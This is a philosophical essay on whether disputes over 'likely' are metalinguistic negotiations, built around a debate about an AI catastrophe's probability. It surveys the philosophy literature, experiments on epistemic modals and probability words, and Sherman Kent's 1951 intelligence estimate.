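Ben's replies also help tell the cases apart. In Case 2 he will dispute Ana's facts or say that they matter less than she thinks. In Case 1 he will say something like "I know, that's why I say 10% and not 1%." In Case 3(a) he will accept that the expert arguments, taken alone, support 60%, but object to basing a warning on them. In Case 3(b) he may also say that long arguments are fragile, but he will mean it as a reason for Ana to lower her credence.

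Any dispute over whether a catastrophe is likely can be made to look like a metalinguistic negotiation, because anyone who denies that it is likely will also think that people shouldn't call it "likely". Chao rejects this reasoning with the example of a student who meets someone who thinks the Earth is flat. The student thinks it wrong to use "Earth" for something flat, but only because she believes that the Earth isn't flat. The merchant in the whale case, by contrast, denied that whales were fish because of what he took "fish" to mean. Ben is like the student in Case 2, where he objects to the label because his credence is 10%, and like the merchant in Case 1, where he denies that the catastrophe is likely because of his view about the label.

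The philosopher Herman Cappelen objects that the metalinguistic account makes implausible predictions about what speakers care about and what they would accept as settling their disputes. Plunkett and Sundell (2022), in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language*, reply that speakers may have other disagreements besides the one their exchange immediately expresses. Two people can negotiate over a word while disagreeing about something else they care about more, so it is no surprise if they mostly talk about that.

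Plunkett and Sundell's reply works well for the callers who argue about whether Secretariat is an athlete, since they have no open question about the horse that could explain why they are arguing. Cappelen's objection is stronger for "likely", because people who argue about an AI catastrophe usually have not settled how probable it is. If a difference in credence explains every reason they give, nothing is left for a negotiation to explain. "Good" is closer to "likely" than to "athlete", because an expressivist can point to conflicting attitudes towards the act or person under discussion. For "likely", the reply works well only when the speakers have agreed on their credences, as in Case 1 and Case 3(a).

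### What a plain "no" shows

Speakers sometimes use negation to reject something other than what a sentence literally says. If someone reports that John saw some of his students, a friend can answer, "He didn't see *some* of his students, he saw *all* of them!" The friend accepts that John saw some and rejects only the suggestion that he missed others. The linguist Laurence Horn calls this metalinguistic negation. Speakers can also use it to reject a presupposition, a word's connotations or its pronunciation.

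According to Horn, metalinguistic negation has recognisable marks. The speaker stresses the rejected word and follows the denial with a correction. The "not" can't be replaced by a prefix such as "un-", so "He's not happy, he's ecstatic" is fine but "He's unhappy, he's ecstatic" is not. Words such as "any" and "ever", which normally go with negation, sound wrong. "Likely" fits the pattern, since "It isn't *likely*, it's *certain*!" is natural, while "It's unlikely, it's certain!" is a contradiction.

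If Ben is objecting to how Ana uses "likely", and not to what she literally says, one might expect him to use metalinguistic negation. But people who argue about whether the racehorse Secretariat is an athlete don't. They can say that the horse is "a non-athlete" or "has not ever been an athlete" without special stress, and Ben can likewise say, "It's unlikely," or "It hasn't ever been likely." This looks like evidence that such disputes concern the literal content.

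Plunkett and Sundell answer with Horn's own explanation of why metalinguistic negation occurs. Taken literally, "He didn't see some of his students, he saw all of them" is contradictory, so the listener looks for another target for "not". When the denial and the correction are consistent, the listener has no reason to look for one. That is why "Sally wasn't able to solve the problem, she didn't solve it" can't mean that she was able to but chose not to, even though the speaker may want to reject only the suggestion that she solved it. "Secretariat is not an athlete, 'athlete' only applies to humans" and Ben's "It isn't likely, people should only say 'likely' above 50%" are also consistent.

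On this explanation Ben's "no" should sound ordinary in Case 1, and it should sound just as ordinary in Cases 2 and 3 whichever account is right. Plunkett and Sundell therefore remove a possible objection, but the data do not favour their account over its rival. (Whether "That's false" would sound as natural as "No" is a separate question.)

### Being wrong about one's own argument

If someone told Ana and Ben that they were arguing about English, they would probably both object that they were arguing about AI. On the metalinguistic account, they could be mistaken about this, which philosophers call speaker error. Cappelen and others think an account of a dispute has a problem if neither party would recognise the dispute as described.

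In *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error*, Plunkett and Sundell (2021) accept that many ordinary speakers would resist the idea that their debates are in any sense about language, and defend their view against the charge that it attributes too many false beliefs to them. In their 2013 paper they point out that the metalinguistic account preserves most of what speakers believe about their disputes. On this account, speakers are right that they really disagree, that the matter is worth arguing about, and that it ultimately concerns how to treat prisoners or season the food. Two people who firmly believe that they are debating the real nature of torture, and then learn that they are negotiating over the word, will still have reason to go on as long as something important depends on the word and they can see that it does.

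Thomasson adds that these disputes concern the world in two ways. The sentences speakers use are about a horse or a family, not about words, and the disputes have practical consequences, such as who receives honours or insurance payments. People are therefore right to protest when told that their argument is "just about language".

How much error the account implies depends on the word. Chao suggests that speakers assume they mean the same thing until the conversation gives them clues that they don't. In Case 1, Ana and Ben can get a very good clue by exchanging percentages, so their error need not last long. The callers who argue about Secretariat already know the horse's record and have no further figure to compare, and people who argue about what is good have no agreed figures at all. The objection is therefore weaker for "likely" than for "athlete" or "good" once speakers have compared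 numbers.

An expressivist who holds that "likely" has a single threshold of 50% also has to say that Ana makes an error in Case 1, by misstating a credence she has just reported. It seems more plausible that she knows her credence but is unclear about what she and Ben are arguing over.

But the objection is very strong against the claim that disputes over "likely" are negotiations in general. In Case 2, Ana and Ben correctly believe that they are arguing about the chance of a catastrophe. Saying that they are arguing about the word would attribute an error to them without explaining anything.

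### When the parties disagree about whether they are arguing over facts

Rudolph argues that some speaker error is unavoidable, because people sometimes disagree about what sort of dispute they are having. In 2019 the *New York Times Magazine* published the 1619 Project, which placed slavery at the centre of American history. Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote in its opening essay that protecting slavery was one of the primary reasons the colonists declared independence. Five historians objected that many colonists opposed slavery, and called the errors they saw in the project "matters of verifiable fact". The project's defenders called these points matters of interpretation, so at least one side was wrong about what sort of dispute they were having.

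Rudolph assumes, as an idealisation, that both sides agreed on which colonists held which views. They could still differ over how many colonists must have had a motive before one can attribute it to "the colonists", and over what makes a reason "primary". A later dispute was about Hannah-Jones's claim that Black Americans fought injustice "for the most part" alone. One historian replied that some white people had always taken part. A journalist who defended the claim didn't deny this, but thought the help was too slight to make it false.

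These examples resemble disputes over "likely" more closely than the Secretariat example does, because "for the most part" and "likely" both raise the question of how much is enough. A critic of Ana in Case 1 could say, "It's a fact that this isn't likely, because the chance is only 10%." Ana could answer that whether 10% is enough is a matter of interpretation.

On Rudolph's view, Ana would be right about that. In the model of common ground as pairs of a world and an interpretation, an interpretation stays open as long as one speaker leaves it open. If the speakers agree on the facts and one of them counts 10% as likely, they can resolve their dispute only if someone changes their interpretation. One test is whether a speaker would withdraw the claim after accepting the other's figures. Ana would do so in Case 2, where a credence of 10% would fall below her threshold, but in Case 1 she already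 shares Ben's figure.

This seems to make things too easy for people who say absurd things. Rudolph imagines someone who says that broccoli is a fruit, admits that it has no seeds, and simply rejects that way of classifying fruit. Another speaker denies that an adult citizen is an eligible voter, knowing the law perfectly well, on the ground that only landowners should count. Both are right that their disputes are about interpretation. But their interpretations are bad ones, and Rudolph gives four common grounds for saying so:

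- An interpretation may depart wildly from common usage without a good reason. Campaigners had a good reason to depart from it when they insisted that forced sex within marriage was rape.
- It may hide a moral wrong or make one easier to commit.
- It may group things in a way that is no use to science, which is partly why astronomers changed the definition of "planet".
- The speaker may have adopted it in bad faith, for reasons that the speaker wouldn't accept elsewhere.

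In Case 1 common usage seems to favour Ben, and Ana would have to argue that a low threshold prevents enough harm to justify departing from it. Scientific usefulness does not favour either threshold, because nothing in nature changes at 5% or 50%. Bad faith is the easiest to check. One critic of the 1619 Project had earlier reviewed a book that made a similar claim about the Revolution, and had not objected to the claim. Ben could look for the same inconsistency in Ana by checking whether she also calls a 10% chance of rain or of losing her job "likely". If she uses the low threshold only for AI, she needs to say why, perhaps by pointing to how much worse the outcome would be.

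Rudolph also explains why someone might insist that a dispute is factual when it isn't. A parent who says "We don't jump on the bed in our house" while watching a child do it is enforcing a rule, not describing the household. Similarly, a critic who says it is simply a fact that a 10% chance isn't likely may mean that nobody should take any other use of "likely" seriously.

### Reasons of the wrong kind

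Marques (2017), in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that a metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Marques criticizes Sundell's proposal that words such as "tasty" and "beautiful" work like "tall", so that their evaluative character comes from negotiations over where to set the threshold. Marques objects that people in such a negotiation can offer any reasons that serve their purposes, whereas a genuine dispute about beauty should depend on aesthetic considerations and not be an attempt to manipulate anyone.

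Marques imagines an ignorant and sexist art critic who has long refused to praise an exceptional painter. The painter seduces the critic, who becomes infatuated and writes that the painter's work is beautiful. The critic's use of the word serves the interests of the people involved but has nothing to do with the work's merits. If using "beautiful" for such reasons can count as negotiating over the word, then such negotiation is not enough to make a dispute aesthetic.

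The argument carries over to probability. Suppose a mayor wants the emergency committee to call an AI catastrophe likely because the city gets a grant for each disaster the committee calls likely, and a rival resists because the mayor's office would control the money. They are negotiating over "likely", and neither has thought about AI. So negotiating over the word is not sufficient for disagreeing about the probability. It isn't necessary either, since Ana and Ben disagree about the probability in Case 2 without differing over the word.

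This objection to treating all disputes over "likely" as negotiations is at least as strong as it is for "beautiful" or "good". People can argue about what counts as an aesthetic reason, but only evidence bears on how probable something is, and the worry that people will panic is not evidence. The objection does not apply to the narrower claim about Case 1 and Case 3(a), because Ana and Ben agree about the probability in those cases and there is no disagreement about it for an account to leave out. Marques's complaint that Sundell leaves the values out of value words is also weaker here, because "likely" behaves like "tall" and its meaning has no evaluative element for a theory to omit.

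### Whether English has already settled the matter

Semantic externalists hold that what people mean by their words depends partly on things outside their minds, such as how their community uses the words or what the words refer to. People used "water" for H₂O long before anyone knew its chemistry. If "likely" works similarly, Ana and Ben mean the same by it because they both speak English, and in Case 1 one of them is wrong. The dispute would then be canonical, whatever they intended.

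Plunkett and Sundell reply that even externalists must treat some disputes as metalinguistic negotiations. Suppose a British and an American employee of a catering company are writing a menu. The British one says that the burgers come with chips. The American says that they don't, despite knowing that they come with what Americans call french fries. Each knows how the other talks, and they are arguing about which word the customers should see. An externalist who insisted that "chips" means the same to both would have to treat British and American English as one language. Plunkett and Sundell think that externalists who accept that this is a negotiation need a principled reason for denying that the dispute about Secretariat is one too. Staff from two agencies whose handbooks define "likely" differently would be in the caterers' position if they had to write a joint warning.

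Even if English fixes the threshold for "likely" at 50%, Ana may be negotiating. Thomasson notes that people often say obviously false things to make a point, as when someone invited to a friend's sixtieth birthday party exclaims, "No way, you are not turning 60!" Ana could likewise call a 10% chance likely, knowing that this is false in standard English, to press for a change in how the word is used. Chao adds that such a speaker directly affects only what people believe and accept about a word, not what it means, though its meaning may shift if enough people change how they use it. Ana might therefore win over the committee without changing what "likely" means in English.

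The objection is weak for thresholds. English seems to settle that "likely" measures probability and to leave the cut-off to the context, as it does with "tall". Someone who thinks that "good" refers to a real moral property can say that people who disagree about what is good are trying to discover what has that property. Ana and Ben have no hidden boundary between 5% and 50% to discover, unless "likely" has one like the boundary Chalmers imagines for "tall". An externalist could say that the committee's purpose fixes the cut-off, in which case Ana and Ben would be arguing about that purpose.

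The objection is stronger for disputes about which evidence "likely" should reflect than it is for disputes about "athlete". English may well require an unqualified "likely" to reflect all the speaker's evidence. If it does, Ana's claim in Case 3(a) is false, whatever she would prefer the word to mean.

Speakers' reactions to correction show how far they defer to the shared language. Many people who learned that their colleagues reserve "likely" for chances above 50% would say, "Sorry, I should have said 'possible'," as an externalist would expect. But if Ana answers, "Then we should stop reserving it, at least in warnings," a dictionary will not settle the argument, because she already knows how the word is used and wants to change it.

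## Experiments on disagreement and on how people read probability words

Ben can answer Ana with "No" or with "What you said is false." If the metalinguistic account of Case 1 is right, he should be willing to say "No" but reluctant to call her statement false, because he objects to how she uses "likely" rather than to the claim she makes with it. Researchers have compared the two replies in experiments, but mostly for "might", which has no threshold to negotiate.

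### Rejecting a claim and calling it false

Khoo distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. When a believer asserts that God exists, an atheist thinks the assertion is false (Type-1 disagreement), while an agnostic disputes it without thinking it false (Type-2 disagreement). Type-2 disagreements also occur in everyday conversation. Suppose two people wonder whether the bank is open on a Saturday, and one says that it is. The other can sensibly reply, "No, it might be open, but today could be a holiday," but it would be odd to reply, "That's false, it might be open."

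Contextualists and relativists expect different reactions when Khoo's investigator says that a mobster, Fat Tony, might be dead. Contextualists say the statement is true if the relevant information leaves his death open. Relativists say its truth depends on the information of whoever is judging it, so it is false for anyone who knows that Fat Tony is alive.

Knobe and Yalcin (2014), in *Epistemic modals and context*, tested this with the original version of the story, in which Fat Tony plants convincing evidence of his own murder. One expert on television says that he is dead, and another says only that he might be. The story makes clear that Fat Tony is alive. In the first experiment, 130 people read the story, and each rated one statement about one of the experts from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). According to Beddor and Egan (2018), in *Might do better*, the average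 rating was about 5 for "What the cautious expert said is true" and about 2 for "What the cautious expert said is false", the opposite of what relativists would have expected.

Three more experiments varied the question. In the second, 123 people read that Fat Tony, watching television, tells his henchmen either that one expert's claim is true or that it is false, and they rated whether they agreed with him. In the third, both experts learn that he is alive and say, "I was wrong," and 82 people rated whether one of them was right to say so. The fourth used an example from MacFarlane in which Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, and George then gets an email showing that Joe is in Berkeley. The 159 participants agreed much more strongly that it was appropriate for Sally to take back what she said (above 5 on average) than that what she said was false (about 3). When Sally said outright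 that Joe was in Boston, participants rated the two judgments about her claim similarly.

Khoo compared rejection with judgments of falsity in a study with 60 participants, who imagined working on Fat Tony's case and knowing that he was alive. Half rated whether they would tell the cautious expert something like "No, Fat Tony is alive," and the other half rated whether the expert's claim was false. For comparison, participants also judged a plain mistake, in which Beth says Jim is at home while he is still at the office.

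Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell's *Norm Conflicts and Epistemic Modals* lists the means for Knobe and Yalcin's second and third experiments. The table gives them alongside Khoo's.

| Study | What participants rated from 1 to 7 | Claim with "might" | Plain claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Yalcin, second experiment | Fat Tony's remark that the claim is true | 4.86 | 2.03 |
| Knobe and Yalcin, second experiment | Fat Tony's remark that the claim is false | 3.19 | 6.77 |
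| Knobe and Yalcin, third experiment | The expert was right to say "I was wrong" | 4.04 | 6.53 |
| Khoo | Would reply "No" and correct the speaker | 5.03 | 5.60 |
| Khoo | The claim is false | 2.42 | 6.10 |

Khoo's participants were nearly as ready to say "No" to the "might" claim as to the plain mistake, but they did not think the "might" claim was false. Khoo concludes that they had a Type-2 disagreement with the expert. One weakness is that the reply they rated also told the expert that Fat Tony was alive, and people may have agreed with it because they wanted the expert to know. A bare "No" would be a better test.

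Knobe and Yalcin suggest that someone who takes back a "might" claim is withdrawing a contribution to the conversation, not admitting that the claim was false. People also take back commands and questions, which are neither true nor false. In the Boston example, Sally no longer wants the people in the conversation to treat it as possible that Joe is in Boston.

These results fit both explanations of Ana and Ben's dispute, since Ben could say "No" to reject either Ana's way of using "likely" or the credence she invites him to share. The results do remove one objection to the metalinguistic account, that a person who says "No" must think the other speaker has said something false. But the participants knew something the expert did not, whereas Ana and Ben have the same information in all three cases. Disagreement between equally informed people might work differently.

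### Whether both speakers can be right

Researchers can ask whether two claims conflict, instead of asking about one speaker's claim. Khoo and Phillips (2017) argue that their results from this method challenge both contextualism and relativism. Participants rated whether at least one of two speakers' claims had to be false. According to Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell, the average rating was 6.03 for conflicting factual claims and 2.64 for pairs that can obviously both be true, such as "I have had breakfast" and "I haven't". For claims with "could", it was 4.13, roughly halfway between.

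Katz (2015), in *Epistemic Modal Disagreement*, asked people directly whether the two claims could both be true. In the first study, 265 people each judged one of four stories.

- In one story, two strangers see a man approaching. The one farther away thinks he might be Fred, and the nearer one thinks he can't be, because Fred has no moustache. About 62% said that both could be right.
- In another, Sally tells George that Joe might be in Boston, and George replies that he can't be, since they have just had breakfast together in Los Angeles. Only 37% said that both could be right.
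- At a bus stop, Sally worries that she and her friend might have missed their bus. A bystander who has been there for an hour mutters to himself that they can't have. Here 74% said that both could be right.
- An FBI agent listens through a hidden microphone as Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, and tells a colleague that he can't be, because agents have arrested him in Los Angeles. Almost exactly half said that both could be right.

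Relativists predict that people will see a conflict in every story. Contextualists can explain the first three stories, since only Sally and George in the Boston story are pooling their information in one conversation. Contextualists have more trouble with the FBI agent, who, like the bystander, is not part of Sally's conversation.

Katz then varied the speakers' relationship and the subject of the story independently. The speakers were in the same conversation or in unrelated ones, or one overheard the other from nearby or from far away. They talked about a performer at a coffee shop, a maths test, a bus or the origins of the Mesoamericans. The 16 resulting stories were spread over four questionnaires with 120 to 150 participants each. Between 46% and 52% of people saw a conflict whatever the speakers' relationship, but the share varied much more with the subject, from 39% for the coffee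 shop to 60% for the origins of the Mesoamericans. The answers differed reliably from an even split in only six of the 16 stories.

Katz suggests that people expect academics and FBI agents to be at odds with the people they are discussing. If so, an audience may think that Ana and Ben disagree about AI partly because a television programme has introduced one as a pessimist and the other as an optimist. Answers in such experiments are also quite noisy. When two travellers flatly contradicted each other about the price of a ticket, 24% of people said that both could be right, and Katz excluded these respondents from the analysis.

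Katz's question measures only whether people see a contradiction. A participant who understood Case 1 as Plunkett and Sundell do should answer that Ana and Ben can both be right, but might still think that the two disagree about how to use "likely". So the 74% who thought that Sally and the bystander could both be right may still have thought that the two disagreed. The study is evidence against the relativist claim that people always see a contradiction, but it does not measure how often they see another kind of disagreement.

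### Different people, different theories

An average near the middle of the scale can hide a split. If half the participants answer 7 and the other half answer 1, the average is 4, though nobody is undecided. When Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell reanalysed the data from Knobe and Yalcin and from Khoo and Phillips, they found that answers about "might" and "could" varied more than answers about plain claims, and that people split between agreeing and disagreeing. They therefore asked whether different people follow different theories.

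They illustrate the theories with a remark by Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease expert during the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020 Fauci said that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine might be effective against the disease. By July he had concluded from the trials that it was not. A contextualist says the remark was true and still is, since it concerned what people knew in March. A relativist says it was true as judged in March and false as judged in July. An objectivist, following a view that Cantwell defends, says it was false all along, because the facts determine whether something might be so. All three agree that Fauci did nothing wrong in saying it.

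In the experiment, 540 people judged 12 stories with this structure. In one, Jed, who has poor eyesight, says at 14:10 that an approaching man might be Fred. Two minutes later, a security guard with a close-up view knows that he isn't. On average, participants said 91% of the time that Jed was justified and 71% of the time that his statement was true at 14:10. They said only 21% of the time that it was still true at 14:12.

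Participants then saw three people's answers, each matching one of the theories, and their criticisms of one another. Participants chose whose work deserved payment. A statistical model sorted the participants into three groups, with 58% giving relativist answers, 24% contextualist and 18% objectivist. The groups had also answered the earlier questions differently. The relativist group, for example, was about 85 percentage points less likely to call a "might" statement true after the new information than before it.

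These results suggest that asking which theory describes "English speakers" may be a mistake, since Ana and Ben could differ in how they judge the truth of the same sentence. This difference would be deeper than the one in Case 1, because they would have different ideas of when someone's earlier claim still counts as true even if they shared a credence, a threshold and all their evidence.

Two features of the study make the size of the relativist group uncertain. All three groups treated "For all we know, that person is Fred" much as they treated "That person might be Fred", although the first sentence, said at 14:10, is explicitly about what the speakers knew then, and a later discovery should not make it false. Participants may have taken "Is it true now?" to ask whether someone could truthfully repeat the sentence now, which would produce relativist answers whatever theory they held. They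 also had to choose one of three answers, none of which was expressivist, so anyone who thought that "might" statements are neither true nor false could not say so.

A week later, 438 of the participants judged speakers who refused to take back earlier statements. Relativism and objectivism both require people to take back a "might" statement once they learn that what they said might be true is false. The results supported relativism less than the judgements of truth had. In a further experiment, people on average had no strong preference about whether speakers should retract such statements, but objectivists who had studied logic thought that they should.

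### Judging whether something is "probably" true

Of these studies, only Beddor and Egan's tested a word with a probability threshold. They suspected that people's verdicts depend on why someone is asking. It would be unhelpful to tell a detective who wants to find Fat Tony that the expert's "might" statement is true, but fair to tell that to a supervisor who wants to know whether the expert did a good job.

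In Beddor and Egan's version of the Fat Tony story, 59% of people rejected the expert's statement when the detective was looking for Fat Tony, compared with 33% when the police were reviewing the expert's competence. Some contextualists could reply that people in the first situation were simply denying that Fat Tony was dead. Beddor and Egan therefore switched to "probably" and made sure that the person answering did not know the facts for certain.

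In the clearest of these experiments, a doctor's first test shows a 75% chance that John does not have strep throat, and she tells him, "You probably don't have strep throat." A second test then shows a 90% chance that he does have it. John asks another doctor whether what the first doctor said is true. In one version he wants to know whether to take antibiotics, and in the other he wants to know whether he can rely on the first doctor, who had interpreted her test correctly.

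The 221 participants chose an answer for the second doctor, and 74% chose "No, it's not" when John was deciding about antibiotics, compared with 39% when he was checking up on the doctor. The "it" in that answer might have referred to John's being free of strep, so Beddor and Egan ran the experiment again with 229 people and the answer "No, what she said isn't true". This time the figures were 73% and 17%.

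John's chance of not having strep is 75% on the first test and 10% after the second. The first doctor's sentence and her evidence stayed the same, but the proportion of people who called the sentence untrue changed by 56 percentage points with the purpose of the question. This is good evidence that people can judge "probably" relative to more than one evidence base, which makes Case 3 possible. It also suggests what Ana and Ben might be arguing about in that case. "Likely" may naturally depend on the experts' arguments if the committee wants to know whether they have a strong case, and on all the evidence if it wants to know how to spend its budget.

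The parallel is limited because the second test in the strep story improves on the first, and nobody would advise John to ignore it, whereas in Case 3(a) neither body of evidence replaces the other. Beddor and Egan also asked participants whether a sentence was true, not what John and his doctors might disagree about. They deliberately asked about truth because "disagreement" can cover conflicts between beliefs, preferences or desires.

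### What numbers people read into the words

If everyone had the same threshold for "likely", Case 1 could not happen. Several relevant studies ask readers to turn a phrase into a number. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu and colleagues (2014) gave people sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines its probability phrases by numerical ranges. The study covered 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they read "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable. Their readings were closer to the official ones when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the phrase. In an earlier experiment by Budescu and colleagues, readers' interpretations departed from the official scale even when they could consult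 it.

This affects the remedy in Case 1. If the emergency committee defines "likely" as "above 50%" in its handbook, most people who hear its warnings will not have read the definition, and even those who have may not apply it. A warning that says "likely (above 50%)" should convey the intended meaning better.

When people say that "likely" means 75%, they are usually estimating the probability the speaker has in mind, not their own threshold, which is the lowest probability they would call likely. Suppose a reader has a threshold of 50% and thinks a speaker who says "likely" could equally well have any probability from 50% to 100% in mind. The reader's best estimate is the midpoint, 75%. By the same reasoning, a reader with a threshold of 5% would estimate 52.5%. Their thresholds differ by 45 percentage points, but their estimates differ by only 22.5. Readers with the same threshold may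 also give different numbers because one of them already thinks the event is improbable or distrusts the speaker. To measure thresholds directly, researchers would have to give people a series of probabilities and ask at which ones they would use the word.

#### Severe outcomes

Ana uses a low threshold for calling a catastrophe "likely" because the harm would be so great. Weber and Hilton (1990) used medical conditions to test whether severity changes how people read probability words. Severe illnesses tend to be rare, so it is hard to separate the effect of severity from the effect of how common people think a condition is. Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, found a clearer effect. People gave the same phrase a higher numerical probability when it described a severe outcome than when it described a milder one.

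Severity does affect how readers interpret "likely", but not in the way that would support Ana. If readers understood that speakers lower the threshold for grave harms, they would infer a lower probability from "likely" when the harm is grave. Ana's "likely" would tell them only that the probability is above 5%. Harris and Corner's readers inferred a higher probability when the harm was grave. Someone who hears Ana call a catastrophe "likely" may therefore overestimate her credence both because they assume a higher threshold than hers and because the outcome is terrible.

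People read bad news this way partly because speakers often soften it. *Maybe, but probably not* (Smith and Jucker, 2014) describes research by Juanchich, Sirota and Butler, who found that people often took a phrase such as "perhaps your stocks will lose their value" as an attempt to be tactful, or to avoid blame if the forecast was wrong, and adjusted their reading of "perhaps" accordingly. Listeners who think Ana is being tactful will assume that she privately expects something worse than her words suggest.

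#### Changing the meaning afterwards

People may also change what they take a word to mean. Piercey (2009), as summarised by Smith and Jucker, studied accounting judgements in which some participants had an estimate in words, such as "It is somewhat possible that the client overstated the value of an asset," and others had one in numbers. After learning whether the prediction had come true, those with the verbal estimate were more likely to redefine the range of probabilities their estimate covered to fit the outcome. Piercey concluded that verbal estimates encourage motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence to suit a conclusion they want to reach.

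Ana and Ben could both reinterpret "likely" after the fact. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, Ana can say that by "likely" she meant only more than 5%. If a catastrophe happens, Ben can say that "not likely" still allowed a substantial chance of one. Neither could so easily redefine "10%". A threshold that a speaker announces only afterwards is therefore poor evidence of the one they had at the time. The ability to redefine "likely" also weakens the test of asking two people what they mean and seeing whether they stop arguing, because a speaker who is losing an argument about the risk can switch to a more convenient definition.

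#### Which possibility a word brings to mind

According to Smith and Jucker, Teigen and Brun (1995) found that verbal probability phrases, unlike numbers, carry a positive or negative direction. The positive "It is probable that the suspect is guilty" and the negative "It is not certain that the suspect is guilty" can both describe a 70% chance of guilt. In research by Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert, people chose between such phrases partly by how the probability contrasted with earlier beliefs. A speaker might say "not certain" to someone who had taken guilt for granted.

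Smith and Jucker give the example of a 10% chance of rain. "There is some chance of rain" draws attention to the rain, while "there is little chance of rain" draws attention to the dry weather. They looked for such choices in six 15-minute conversations between students in California. In three cases the speakers negotiated how often something happened, as when one thought that most operas were in German and the other replied that they were mostly in Italian. More often they agreed on the frequency but negotiated how to look at it. One student, who travelled for work, said that he went sightseeing "if we have time". His partner answered "usually no", and the student repeated the phrase with a mild curse. Both phrases fit the same facts, but "usually no" made his travels sound disappointing.

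This suggests another way to understand Case 1. Perhaps Ana wants the committee to think about the 10% chance in which a catastrophe happens, and Ben wants it to think about the other 90%. Their dispute would then be more about what deserves attention than about the threshold. But unlike "some chance" and "little chance", "likely" and "not likely" cannot both describe 10% unless the threshold changes. Ana could have drawn attention to the catastrophe by saying "there is a real chance of it". By choosing "likely", she took on a claim about the word that Ben can challenge. Smith and Jucker also use "negotiation" more broadly than Plunkett and Sundell do. The students were trying to share an outlook, and nothing suggests that they cared how anyone should use "usually".

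The 2026 studies *Consistent but Miscalibrated* and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* also report that people read probability words differently. The metalinguistic account needs such differences, but people can differ without negotiating over what a word should mean. Someone who reads "likely" as 60% may never notice, or care, that someone else reads it as 80%.

### An experiment with the credence held fixed

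A direct test would keep both speakers' credences the same, vary the threshold and the evidence base, and have participants say what the speakers disagree about. None of the studies above does this. Beddor and Egan's strep experiments come closest, since they state the probabilities and use "probably". But the evidence changes between one doctor's statement and the next doctor's verdict, and participants judge only truth.

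Participants could read a conversation in which Ana and Ben first write down their credences and show them to each other. Ana then says the catastrophe is likely, and Ben says it isn't. Four versions of the conversation would distinguish between the two explanations.

| Version | Credences | Thresholds | Evidence for "likely" | Metalinguistic prediction: they disagree about | Expressivist prediction: they disagree about |
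|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 10% and 10% | 5% and 50% | The same | How to use "likely" | Nothing, or Ana has misused the word |
| Case 3(a) | 10% and 10% | 50% and 50% | Different | Which evidence "likely" should track | Nothing, or Ana has misused the word |
| Comparison | 10% and 10% | 50% and 50% | The same | Nothing, since Ana has made a slip | Nothing, since Ana has made a slip |
| Case 2 | 60% and 10% | 50% and 50% | The same | The chance of a catastrophe | The chance of a catastrophe |

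The thresholds are hard to convey without giving away the answer. If the story says that Ana's threshold is 5%, participants will realise that the experiment is about words. The story could instead mention that Ana called a 10% chance of a rail strike "likely" last month and that Ben objected. It could convey their evidence by showing the notes each of them was speaking from.

Participants should first say in their own words what, if anything, Ana and Ben disagree about, because a list of options would suggest answers to them. Researchers who do not know which version each participant read could sort these answers. After giving their own answers, participants could choose from a list that includes the chance of a catastrophe, the evidence to rely on, the use of the word, what the city should do, and no disagreement. They could also rate "No" and "That's false" as replies, as in Khoo's study.

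Katz's results are a reason to use several stories. The proportion who saw a conflict varied by 21 percentage points depending only on the subject, so a difference of that size between two versions would mean little if each used a different story. Stories about a flood, a bank failure and a drug's side effects would show whether the answers hold beyond AI. Each participant should also judge several versions, so that researchers can tell whether individuals are undecided or the group is split.

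Varying the emergency committee's funding rule could distinguish the accounts more sharply. In half the stories, the committee would fund a plan for anything it calls "likely", and in the other half it would decide by the percentages. On the metalinguistic account, participants in Case 1 should expect Ana and Ben to argue for longer when the label determines funding. On an account that appeals only to credences, the funding rule should make no difference, since it changes neither speaker's credence.

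Because Plunkett and Sundell allow for speaker error, they could explain away participants' answers that Ana and Ben were arguing about AI. They would have more difficulty if participants expected the argument to continue unchanged after the word had stopped mattering.

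## Records of disputes over "serious possibility" and "plausible" in intelligence and climate work

Unlike Ana and Ben in such an experiment, real people seldom write down their credences before they argue. In 1951 a group of American officials agreed on a phrase for the chance of a war, and one of them asked the others only afterwards what odds they had in mind.

### A phrase that everybody accepted

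In March 1951 US intelligence officials issued an estimate that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". About twenty experts had worked on the draft, and representatives of the intelligence agencies had approved the final wording.

Sherman Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that, a few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, a member of the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw such documents, said he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20.

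The Board members probably disagreed widely about the odds of an attack, but there was no dispute because nobody had contradicted anybody. If the figures were the members' credences, the member at 20% would have needed evidence 16 times as probable if an attack was coming as if one was not to reach 80%, since the odds would have to go from 1:4 to 4:1. This disagreement could have stayed hidden even if the members all had the same threshold for "serious possibility". If they all used the phrase for anything above 15%, they could all sincerely accept the sentence. The Board's situation is the reverse of Case 1, in which Ana and Ben share a credence but choose opposite words.

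Kent's question leaves some doubt about whether the members were reporting their own credence or the odds they thought the phrase conveyed. The difference between Kent and the Policy Planning Staff is clearly about what the phrase conveyed, because Kent describes how the staff read it, not how probable they thought an attack was.

The officials may also have been judging from different evidence. They wrote that they could not determine which course the Kremlin was likely to adopt, and based "serious possibility" on the military and propaganda preparations of the Soviet satellites. One member could have considered only those preparations, and another the whole situation, including Soviet intentions, though Kent does not mention anyone doing this. The words "should be considered" also recommend paying attention to the threat, and people can easily agree to that without agreeing on its probability.

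The expressivist account, which explains such disputes by differences in how probable people think an event is, therefore explains most of what Kent found among his colleagues. The metalinguistic account has little to explain until someone argues for a particular way of using the words, as Kent soon did.

### Poets and mathematicians

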